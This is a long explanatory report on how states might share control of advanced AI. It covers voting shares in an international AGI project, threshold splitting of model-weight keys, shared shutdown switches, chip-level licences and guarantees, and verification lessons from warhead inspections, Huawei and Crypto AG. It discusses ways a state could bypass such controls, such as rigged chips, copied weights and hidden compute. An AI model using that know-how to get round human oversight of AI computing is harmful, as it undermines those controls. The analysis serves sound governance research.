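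The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025 that companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. Foreign governments could buy voting rights without negotiating a treaty, and the host government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom argues that established property law may be more reliable than a new international body, and that broad ownership would be fairer than a purely American project.

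The weaker partner's influence would depend on what kind of shares it could buy. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to founders, carry 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. The host government could still regulate the company and restrict its exports. Foreign shareholders might then, like Iran, have a right to dividends but not to the product.

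| Design | Who decides ordinary matters | What the weaker members can block |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States, if enough allies attend | Fourteen kinds of decision, if enough of them unite |
| Intelsat, 1973 | A qualified majority of the board on matters of substance | A decision of substance, with four board members and over a third of the votes |
| MacAskill's main proposal | The United States | Major decisions, with any four founders |
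| MacAskill's draft treaty | The United States | Perhaps nothing, depending on which shares count |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, after notice or consultation | Nothing by vote, but they can leave |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | The United States and China together | Nothing, unless they gain a council seat |
| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Depends on the class and number of their shares |

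### Whether American dominance is a fair price

MacAskill gives two reasons for the American majority. The first is feasibility. The United States leads in AI, and if it refused to join, it or its companies would probably develop AGI without giving allies any vote. Even a veto over a few decisions would leave allies better off than that. The second is speed, since a member with 52 per cent can settle routine matters without weeks of negotiation.

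Intelsat supports the first reason better than the second. The American majority helped make the 1964 deal acceptable in Washington, and the allies gained technical knowledge and, later, a much larger say. Intelsat also moved quickly, reaching global coverage five years after its founding. But Forethought attributes the speed of the agreement to American urgency, a small group of negotiators and the decision to postpone the hardest questions. A project could have all three without giving one member control of every ordinary decision.

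Belfield compares private, national and allied projects, and ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, second for security and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, but if they are right, the project that would serve the allies best is also the least feasible, and they could lose it by demanding more votes.

The main argument against a permanent American majority on most questions is that ordinary decisions shape the major ones. The United States could decide how much to spend, what to research and perhaps when to train. By the time the founders voted on releasing a model, it might be the only one available, and refusing it would mean losing benefits that their own citizens had paid for. Such a majority is poorly suited to MacAskill's aim of preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than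 people.

The smaller founders might also lose much of their leverage while waiting for permanent terms, unlike the Europeans after 1964. MacAskill's draft postpones those terms until up to five years after the project achieves AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner.

The smaller founders would gain more from a longer list of major decisions than from extra shares. Doubling their combined stake to 30 per cent would not change any ordinary decision as long as the United States kept 52 per cent. If the treaty listed the budget and the start of each large training run as major decisions, and kept the founders' rule, any four of the smaller founders could block either one with their existing shares. Intelsat's members had this kind of say over budgets and launches in 1964, when the American share was larger than the one MacAskill proposes.

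## Dividing control of an AI system by encryption and hardware

A treaty can give a country a vote, but it cannot force the country that houses the computers to respect the result. If the founders of MacAskill's project voted against releasing a model that was running in an American data centre, the American government could release it anyway. Forethought says the project would guard against this by encrypting the model's weights, if that proves technically feasible, and dividing the keys so that nobody could use the weights until two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to shutdown switches.

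### Splitting a secret into shares

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, which is a secret number. The founders could therefore divide control of an enormous set of weights by dividing one short key. *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, describes a way to do this called threshold secret sharing. Any group of the agreed size can recover the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. This works better than cutting the key into pieces, which would give each founder some of the digits and make the key unusable if one piece were lost.

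Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three officials should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks another number at random, say 3, and defines the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each official receives the value of the line at one point:

- at x = 1, 7 + 3 = 10, so the share is 10;
- at x = 2, 7 + 6 = 13, so the share is 2;
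- at x = 3, 7 + 9 = 16, so the share is 5.

The secret is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives. Any two officials can work it out, because two points determine a line. From x = 1 to x = 2 the value changes from 10 to 2, a difference of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and the value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. The officials with shares 2 and 5 also find a slope of 3, and they calculate the secret as 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. The shares 10 and 5 are two steps apart and differ by −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, so they also give a slope of 3.

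An official who has only the share 10 learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10, and if the secret were 4, the slope would have to be 6. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so all 11 secrets remain equally likely.

Real keys use far larger numbers, and a higher threshold needs a curve instead of a line. For a six-of-nine rule, the founders would use a curve that takes six points to determine. A thief with five shares would learn nothing about the key, and the founders could lose three shares and still recover it.

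They could also replace the shares regularly without changing the key. In the small example, a new line with slope 5 gives the shares 1, 6 and 0. A thief who combined the first official's old share, 10, with the second official's new one, 6, would get 3 instead of the key, 7.

Governments may already use rules of this kind for weapons. The textbook *Cryptography* cites a 1992 report in *Time* magazine that control of Russia's nuclear weapons required any two of three parties (the president, the defence minister and the defence ministry).

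### Who could unlock the model

If each of the nine founders had one equal share, any six could unlock the model. The United States would need five others to unlock it, but any six of its eight allies could do so even after the United States had voted down the model's release.

A rule that required the United States and any five others would remove that possibility.

| Who agrees | Any six founders | The United States and any five others |
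|---|---|---|
| The United States and four others | Locked | Locked |
| The United States and five others | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Six others, without the United States | Unlocked | Locked |
| All eight others, without the United States | Unlocked | Locked |

The founders could build this rule into the shares. Shamir's paper describes a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. The founders would create 12 shares, give four to the United States and one to each of the eight others, and require nine. The United States and any five others would have the required nine shares, while all eight others without the United States would have only eight.

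Under either rule, any four of the smaller founders can stop the United States from unlocking a model. If they give the United States a veto, they keep that power but lose the power to unlock a model without the United States, which they would need if it left the project or cut them off. A country that fears abandonment should therefore prefer equal shares, while one that mainly fears reckless American use loses little by accepting the veto. The United States would almost certainly insist on a veto, since it would otherwise be paying for a model that its partners could use against its wishes.

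One compromise would be a different key for each model. New models would need American agreement, but any six founders could unlock a model the project had already approved for release. Each founder would also have to keep a copy of the encrypted weights, because a key is useless without them.

### What a split key does not control

A split key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. During training the weights exist in usable form, so whoever runs the computers could copy them before anyone encrypts them. Any machine that creates the key, or later combines its shares, has access to the whole key.

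Unlocking the model creates a bigger problem, because the weights then run on someone's machines and the operator can copy them. Six governments might unlock a model for medical research and find that one of them was also using it to break into foreign networks. Locking the original again would not affect any copy that government had made. A permissive action link has to protect a bomb only until its single use, but an operator can use the same weights indefinitely.

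### Shared shutdown switches

The proposal includes switches in case the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI. Half of the project's computing would be on American territory. It is unclear whether one leader could shut down a data centre alone or would need others to agree.

Suppose each of the nine leaders has a 1 per cent chance per year of pressing the switch by mistake, independently of the others. If one press is enough, the chance of a false shutdown in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent. If two leaders have to press, it falls to about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose the United States seizes the data centres, and each of the other eight leaders has an even chance of noticing in time and pressing. The chance that at least one would press is 99.6 per cent, and the chance that at least two would is 96.5 per cent. On these assumptions, requiring two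 presses is much better. In reality, leaders would often rely on the same intelligence, so a single false report could mislead several of them at once.

A false alarm during training would be expensive but not ruinous, because developers regularly save copies of a model and can resume from the latest one. A computer cluster that cost $20.6 billion, the price Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2028, and lasted four years would lose about $14 million in value for each idle day. Shutting down a model that hospitals and power companies relied on could do far more harm.

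The more harm a shutdown would do, the more a founder can gain by threatening one. A country that made little use of the model could demand contracts or money in return for not shutting it down. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see some value in such leverage. They consider an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. They would not expect any bloc to do this regularly, but the possibility could help trailing states persuade the leaders to slow down or share technology.

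Soldiers who seized a data centre could also defeat the switch by cutting the cable that carried its signal. Engineers can avoid this problem by designing chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to control AI through hardware, including a design with thousands of small blocks spread across a chip. Each block disables part of the chip when its authorised allowance of use runs out. In another design, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. The licence is a digital message that the issuer signs with a private key. The chip can check that a licence is genuine if it stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can alter (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

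Sharing the power to start a training run is harder. In a scheme that Belfield describes, chips would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Each government would need to know enough about the run to judge it, even though some details might be commercial secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that such a scheme could give enormous power to every party with a veto. If one government failed to answer, the run could not begin. Ansari found no prototype of such a system and gave it the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". Ansari rated off-switches one step higher, as plausible but still in need of research.

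Stopping the model is simpler because governments do not have to agree on what it should do next. But a shutdown cannot prevent people from running weights already copied to other computers. The United States would also have access to the switches, including those for the half of the computing outside its territory, which would give it another way to cut off its partners.

### Rules built into the chip

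Chips that controlled the use of the weights could fill some of these gaps. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency, and proposes a design for this. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving would pass through that processor, which could check a computation against a set of rules, block it, and sign statements about what the chip had done. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger the deletion of its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. Nobody could trigger this response remotely.

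The guarantee processor could also encrypt a model's weights so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. Norland could then put a model on sealed chips in Sund, where Sund could use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. This would give Sund more secure access than a hosted model would, and Norland would keep more control than if it published the weights. Petrie and colleagues call this access irrevocable, but that would be true only if Norland could not stop the chips through their rules or licences.

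Those rules would have to change as AI changed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out how a chip could require several states to approve an update:

1. The states prepare new software for the guarantee processor, including any new rules.
2. Each state that approves signs a digital fingerprint of the software with its own private key.
3. The chip calculates the fingerprint itself and checks each signature against its list of public keys.
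4. It ignores unknown signers, counts each state once, and accepts the software only if enough states have signed.

Each state keeps its private key, so no machine ever holds all the keys, whereas a machine that reassembles a split secret holds the whole secret. The weak point is the list of signers, because an update can change it. Under a six-of-nine rule, six states could remove the other three unless changes to the list required all nine signatures.

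A chip owner might ignore an unwelcome update. To prevent this, each version would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would then lock down. But this would give power to any state whose signature was essential. If it had secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips, it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the states extend the current version when they cannot all agree on a new one. If five of nine signatures were enough for an extension, shutting down the chips would take five refusals. With only three states and a majority rule, two could make demands of the third. Letting a single state extend the version would prevent such blackmail but make cheating easier, because a state could agree to stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

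Another safeguard is a permanent set of basic rules that the chip returns to when an update expires. These could always allow small computing jobs and the use of models that the states had already approved. Sund would then keep a useful service even if it lost every argument about new rules. However, engineers might not be able to fix a security flaw in the permanent rules, and Aarne and Petrie think such rules would be hard to support in early versions of the technology.

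### Guarantees of power and sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that states could make with such chips. A balance-of-power guarantee stops one state from getting far ahead in AI, for instance by limiting the computing power used in training or requiring states to share their best models. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading state advance but restricts what it may do to other states. The leading state might promise not to develop technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents, or to use AI weapons only for defence.

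The leader would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, which would let it keep most of its advantage. The trailing state has good reason to want more, because nobody can list in advance every invention that might threaten a nuclear deterrent, and by the time a new one appeared, the trailing state might be too weak to object. Limits on computing are easier to check, although the leader could still pull ahead by finding better training methods.

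Aarne and Petrie also calculated when two rival blocs would keep an agreement. They assigned a value of 1 to cooperation, W to winning the race, and 0 to losing it or to a catastrophe. A bloc does better on average by breaking the agreement if W × (1 − c) × p is greater than 1, where c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe. If W is 1.5 and c is 10 per cent, p must be above about 74 per cent for a bloc to do better by breaking the agreement.

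That result is encouraging for evenly matched rivals, but less so for Sund. If Norland were so far ahead that p was 90 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth about 1.2 to it. Norland would then keep the agreement only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 26 per cent, or if Sund had some other way to deter cheating.

### Trusting a chip that one side designed

Rules built into a chip do not protect Sund if Norland designed the chip and left itself a way to bypass them. China has raised this concern about American hardware. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location-tracking features could serve as back doors into secure systems. Nvidia denied it.

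The quickest approach would be to use an existing design and let experts from every state examine it. Publishing the design would help, but reviewers can miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. If the states designed the parts together, each could make the others justify every choice, which would make it harder to introduce a hidden weakness. Inspectors would still have to check that the factory had built the agreed design.

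Two states that could not work together might each make a guarantee processor and put both in every enclosure. The chip would run only while the two processors gave the same answers, so a back door in Norland's processor would not be enough to bypass the rules. A third country could trust the chip if it believed the two makers would not conspire. But either maker could stop the chip by programming its processor to disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and accepting the majority's answer. A weaker partner would need a chip industry, or an ally with one, to supply a processor of its own.

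*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check AI computing without any chip that both sides must trust. The method uses ordinary components and relies more on guards and inspections.

### Unsolved engineering and the tests so far

The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. Petrie and Aarne think national governments can probably break into the best enclosures available today, though the cost per chip is unknown. The enclosure must also release up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, which may require openings for air or liquid that an attacker could exploit. Technicians could not open it for routine repairs without weakening its security, so manufacturers might have to seal spare chips inside.

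Writing the rules is difficult too. A chip may be able to count calculations, but whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the result.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin serious work. Adding parts to existing equipment would be faster, but attackers could remove them more easily. Petrie and Aarne proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum article from about the start of 2026, reports that such projects had received only about $4 million. Developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but no project on the full design was active when the article appeared. Start-ups such as Tamper Sec were still working on physical protection for existing servers.

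More limited tests have continued. Lawfare describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, where participants could inspect each other's code before running it on private data from several organisations. In November 2026, *WADJET* reported experiments on authorising whole computing jobs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The experiments are relevant to approving a training run before it starts, but a frontier run uses thousands of much more powerful chips working together.

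The chip controls closest to wide use are American and one-sided. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies where their chips are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that three days later, congressional leaders cleared the way for the annual defence bill to include the Chip Security Act, which would require such tracking by law.

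The act would let Washington locate chips but not disable them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports it, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced processors to check for a valid licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If the United States alone could issue these licences, allies could lose the use of chips they had already bought. Japan's planned Noetra cluster, which could otherwise run for years without American permission, would stop when its licences expired.

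Aarne and Petrie describe a version that would protect allies better, in which a chip accepts a licence from any one of several states. If Japan were one of nine issuers, it could keep its own chips running even if the other eight refused to license them. The United States could then disable a chip only if every other issuer agreed, so allies would probably have to bargain for this arrangement before the chips were designed.

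## Checking equipment that may not be opened

Even if Japan were one of nine states licensing AI chips, it would need to know that the chips ran only as licensed. If a supplier refuses to let its partner open the equipment, as with sealed reactors and black-box centrifuges, the partner has to find another way to check the supplier's claims.

Governments have done some of the most careful work on this problem for nuclear warheads. Suppose Norland declares that a sealed container holds one of its warheads, which it is about to dismantle under a treaty with Sund. Sund needs to check this, but Norland must keep Sund from learning anything else, because detailed radiation measurements could reveal the warhead's design. If Sund has no nuclear weapons, revealing the design would also breach both countries' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

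Sund and Norland could use an information barrier, a device that measures an object in detail but displays only whether the object passed. Tolk (2007), of the American laboratory Sandia, distinguished two checks on such a device. Sund has to authenticate it, confirming that it works as specified and that nobody has modified it to falsify the result. Norland has to certify that the device will not leak secrets.

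These checks interfere with each other. If Sund brings the device, Norland may suspect a hidden recorder. If Norland supplies it, Sund may suspect that the light turns green whatever is in the container. Sund cannot take the device home afterwards to inspect it, because its memory might still hold secret data.

Norland could build ten identical devices and let Sund pick one at random to use and dismantle the other nine. If Norland had rigged two or more, Sund would find at least one of them. If Norland had rigged only one, Sund would have a 10 per cent chance of picking it for use and so missing it. This assumes that Sund's engineers can recognise a rigged device when they take it apart.

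*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes another approach, in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurements and the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. Each side also has its own unit for receiving the result.

### Rehearsals with a mock bomb

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first research on this problem conducted jointly by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes their exercises, which involved two invented countries. Torland had ten nuclear bombs left and invited Luvania, which had none, to verify that it was dismantling one of them. To avoid spreading weapons knowledge, the Norwegians played the nuclear state and the British played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium.

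The two countries designed an information barrier together, and each built one. A detector measured the energies of the gamma rays from a container, and an electronic unit compared them with those of the declared material. The unit showed a green light if enough of the material was present and a red light if not, then deleted its data.

In the main exercise, in Norway in June 2009, the hosts took several days to dismantle the bomb and moved its core between sealed containers. At each stage the inspectors used the barrier on the container that the hosts said held the core, and ordinary radiation detectors on all the others to make sure nobody was removing radioactive material. They also had to use seals supplied by the hosts on doors and containers. To stop the hosts from swapping the seals, the inspectors added glitter in glue, photographed its random pattern and later compared the photographs.

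The barrier showed green all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the object they had followed went through the declared process, but they could not confirm that it was a real bomb, because Torland could have presented a fake that contained the right material. The two governments called this the initialisation problem and did not solve it.

The exercise also left open how to trust the barrier itself, because the participants only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment. The barrier's design does make it easier to check. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to replace any module and can then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data and set the colour of the light.

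The exercise also exposed more ordinary faults. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles. Covers that hid secret tools could also have hidden radioactive material. At times there were too few hosts to watch all the inspectors, so some could have made their own measurements.

The partners later adapted the barrier to check whether plutonium was weapons-grade without revealing its exact composition, and tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to authenticate. But Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described the barrier as a research tool and listed trust in the technology as a subject for further work. Both countries have since worked in a larger group, the Quad Nuclear Verification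 Partnership, which held an exercise at a British air base in 2017, according to NTI, an American non-profit.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier measures a secret and then hides it, so both sides have to trust its electronics. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a way to avoid recording the secret in readable form. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything more. The protocol compares a warhead with a template, another warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A machine sends neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count those that arrive.

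The full design uses many detectors, but this example uses one per object. Suppose the template would add 300 counts to a detector, and the two sides have agreed that every final reading should be 1,000. To keep the 300 secret, the owner privately exposes each detector to neutrons before the inspection until it holds 700 counts. A genuine warhead adds 300 and brings the reading to 1,000, but the inspector never learns how that total divides into 700 and 300. An altered warhead that adds 350 produces 1,050 and fails.

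An owner who wanted to pass off the altered warhead could preload its detector with 650 counts instead. To prevent this, the inspector waits until the owner has prepared both detectors, then randomly chooses which one goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead under test.

| Tested warhead | Detector behind the template | Detector behind the tested warhead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
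| Genuine | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | Passes |
| Altered, equal preloads | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 700 + 350 = 1,050 | Fails |
| Altered, unequal preloads, lucky placement | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 650 + 350 = 1,000 | Passes |
| Altered, unequal preloads, unlucky placement | 650 + 300 = 950 | 700 + 350 = 1,050 | Fails |

The cheating owner has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in a single test. If the inspector repeats the test with freshly prepared detectors, the chance of escaping every time falls to about 3 per cent after five rounds and below 0.1 per cent after ten. The random choice poses no risk to an honest owner, because both detectors hold the same preload.

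Real neutron counts vary by chance. A reading that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a single reading of 1,050 would prove little. With 100 times as many neutrons, the test would compare 100,000 with 105,000, a difference of 5,000, while the typical variation would be only about 316.

This variation could also reveal the secret. If the owner preloaded exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, typically by about 17. An inspector who saw readings vary by 17 instead of 32 could square 17 to get the secret count, roughly 300. The preload therefore has to vary randomly too, by the amount normal for 700 counts, so that the total varies like any other count of 1,000.

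The method protects only an honest owner's secrets, since an inspector who sees a reading of 1,050 learns that the altered warhead adds 50 counts more than the template. It also doesn't solve the initialisation problem, because two identical fakes would both pass. Inspectors could reduce that risk by choosing the template at random from warheads on deployed missiles, since a country would be reluctant to deploy fakes.

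In 2016 Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a system that could tell whether two arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, used instead of real warheads, matched without revealing what the arrangements were. Their detectors contained droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons struck them, so there were no electronics to rig. In 2018 Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested a different method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They sent high-energy light through mock warheads and onto a metal foil whose composition the warhead's owner could keep secret, so the detectors recorded only the combined effect of the warhead and the foil. The method distinguished mock warheads containing uranium from fakes containing lead.

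### Huawei's source code

Warhead inspectors have to manage without the design. Britain had much better access to telephone network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, including its source code, the instructions that programmers write. Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Oxfordshire in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. It owned the centre, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) shows how the government tried to keep the work independent:

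- The centre's 39 staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the programme of tests.
- The staff sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei simultaneously. They could delay giving Huawei the details of a flaw of national importance, and did so in 2019.
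- An outside firm, Ernst & Young, audited the centre's independence every year.
- The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

In 2018 the staff reported several hundred flaws and other problems to British telephone companies. In 2019 they completed 42 product evaluations, and the NCSC made Huawei repair critical flaws that the staff had found.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) judged that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. Two years later, the board could offer only "limited assurance", because nobody could confirm that the programs running in British networks were built from the code the centre's staff had examined. The NCSC blamed the defects in Huawei's software on poor engineering, which any attacker could exploit, and did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused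 them.

To check that the source code matched the equipment, the staff had to build a working program from the code themselves and compare it with the version Huawei supplied to customers. Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code. Huawei had supplied the full code by the end of 2017, but the comparison still failed for most products. Some of Huawei's tools produced different programs from the same code, and the staff could not recreate many of the computer set-ups Huawei had used to build the originals.

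The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that the staff and Huawei's engineers had eventually got one product to match, but no British company could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. By the end of 2019 they had matched eight builds. But Huawei still treated each match as a special project, and Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station. A match also showed only that the staff had examined the right code, not that the code was safe.

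Even Britain's power to choose what to test had limits. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that a contractual matter restricted the NCSC's choice of products in practice, and that Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The board was still satisfied with the centre's independence and found that the late deliveries did no harm.

American sanctions did more to disrupt the work. They made it harder for the centre to obtain testing tools, until Huawei moved the centre into a separate company. They also forced Huawei to replace American components, so the staff had to examine new hardware, and their knowledge of the old equipment was of limited use. In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027, after the NCSC concluded that the sanctions would prevent it from giving sufficient assurance about some products.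 Knowledge of AI systems would also become less useful if suppliers changed the chips or software faster than inspectors could examine them.

### Crypto AG's cipher machines

The Huawei staff found bad engineering in a product whose owner everyone knew, but the more than 100 states that bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG were not told who owned it. Greg Miller reported in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), an investigation for The Washington Post, that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 and hidden their ownership behind companies in Liechtenstein. The machines' output looked random but repeated itself often enough for American codebreakers to read the messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

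Most of the checks that worked elsewhere would have failed here. A customer who tested a machine would have found that it encrypted and decrypted messages correctly. Comparing a machine with its plans would have revealed nothing, because the weakness was in the plans. Choosing machines at random would not have helped, since every machine of that type had the same weakness. An audit of the owners might have aroused suspicion, but the companies in Liechtenstein existed to make such an audit fail.

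An independent attempt to break the cipher was the check most likely to have exposed the weakness. Two Crypto AG engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Jürg Spörndli, tried this in the late 1970s on the HC-570. By Miller's account, they concluded that they could break it by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. A customer needed skilled codebreakers to repeat that work. States with such people could often design their own machines, so the states that most needed to buy from Crypto AG were the least able to test what they bought.

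### Accounting for the use of AI chips

An agreement on AI might ban training runs above a certain size, or require developers to test a model before releasing it. The prover would have to show that it was keeping the rule without handing over its models, data or code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 interviews with experts to work out how states might check rules that apply to thousands of AI chips running for months. They divided the task into four parts. The verifier must confirm that:

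- the prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says it did;
- those models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires;
- the declared work accounts for all the computing done in known data centres;
- the prover has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

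| Layer | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which programs the chips ran | An untrusted manufacturer may have rigged them | Some features exist, but not secure enough |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computing the chips did | Needs separate trusted computers to check the declared work | Needs research and development |
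| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Loyal or few accomplices may keep quiet | Available with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Available with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

The sensor layer works like bookkeeping. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Norland gives Sund a sealed record meant to cover everything the chips did, and Sund picks entries at random to run again. If 10 per cent of the entries were false, re-running 30 random entries would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one false entry. As with the preloaded detectors, Norland must commit itself before it knows what Sund will choose. The power meters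 then show whether the chips did much more work than the record contains.

If Sund can account for 95 per cent of the chip-hours, 360,000 remain unexplained each month. Over a year that comes to about 4.3 million, enough for a forbidden training run that needed 4 million. If the gap were only 2 per cent, the yearly total would be about 1.7 million, which would not be enough, though Norland might still combine the gaps at several data centres.

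Sund also needs somewhere to re-run the work. Norland would not send its model to computers in Sund, and Sund would not trust computers that Norland controlled alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Repeating an AI computation can give slightly different results, so the two sides would have to agree on how large a difference Sund should ignore.

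Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simpler safeguard in which inspectors limit the connections between small groups of chips, for instance groups of 128. Each group could still answer users' questions, which needs little data from other groups, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts needed for a big training run. This would require physical access and monitoring but no access to the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work by power use alone if a state was determined to disguise the difference.

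The nearest hardware equivalent of matching Huawei's code is to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. A match would not rule out a deliberate weakness in the design itself, like those in Crypto AG's machines.

The six layers may also be less independent than they appear. If three independent layers each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But if all three relied on the same rigged component, one trick could defeat them all, and the chance of missing the violation could be close to 30 per cent.

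Estimates of readiness differ widely. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of research, but that engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round the technical layers until there is substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for hardware methods that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to complete impossibility.

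Physical access could replace some of the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A government that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than one that could wait for better devices.

### When the inspectors know less than the hosts

Most of these plans assume two capable rivals, such as the United States and China. Sund might have no chip designers and few people who had trained a large model. The British and Norwegian exercises partly show how this matters. In 2009 the inspectors came from Britain, which had built nuclear weapons for more than half a century, and they finished with high confidence. In December 2010 the countries swapped roles, and inspectors from Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

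The Norwegians had no plans of the building, and their hosts' ambiguous language led them to misunderstand what it was for. Because the container's construction was secret, they could not judge whether their seals and detector would work on it, or how the hosts might make the detector give a false reading. They failed to develop a suitable inspection strategy.

The comparison is an imperfect test of expertise. The organisers had told the British hosts to put security first and to help only when asked, while the 2009 hosts had been very cooperative. The 2010 visit was also only preparatory. Still, someone who already knows how such a site works can fill in some of what the host leaves out and tell which missing details matter.

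Inexperienced inspectors may also be too easily reassured. In the 2009 exercise, the two teams became friendlier over the week. Norway and the United Kingdom later warned that inspectors can mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American and British exercise in 2010–11 showed that confidence can also disappear quickly.

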